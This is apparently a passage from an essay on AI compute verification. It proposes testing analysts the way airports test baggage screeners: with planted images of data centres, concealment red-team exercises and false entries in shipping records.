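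Airports have used this method for many years. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether he or she caught it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, concluded that airports should combine many results before judging a screener. They also recommended a large, representative collection of threats. The same object can be easy or hard to see depending on its angle, what overlaps it and how cluttered the bag is, so two screeners' scores are comparable only if their test images were about equally difficult.

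A verification body would have to vary its test images in the same way, with different seasons, camera angles and surroundings. Someone outside the analysis team would also have to keep a list of the test images and remove them before any report left the office. Airports do not need this safeguard because their tests end at the X-ray machine, but a planted picture of a data centre could end up in a report and lead to an accusation against a real country.

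Airport tests cannot show whether screeners would recognise a weapon unlike anything in the collection, and a verification body would have the same problem with new forms of concealment. Wasil and colleagues suggest exercises in which one team devises ways to hide a data centre and another works out how to detect it. A cooperative state could go further by disguising a real cluster and letting the body search for it. This would test the whole process from the satellite to the nomination, but only against methods the first team had thought of.

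Some violations would not be visible in an image. A smelter with 1,000 chips inside would look like any other smelter, so a high catch rate on test images would not show how likely analysts are to detect the chips. To test that, the body would have to plant false entries in the shipping and purchase records that its analysts check.
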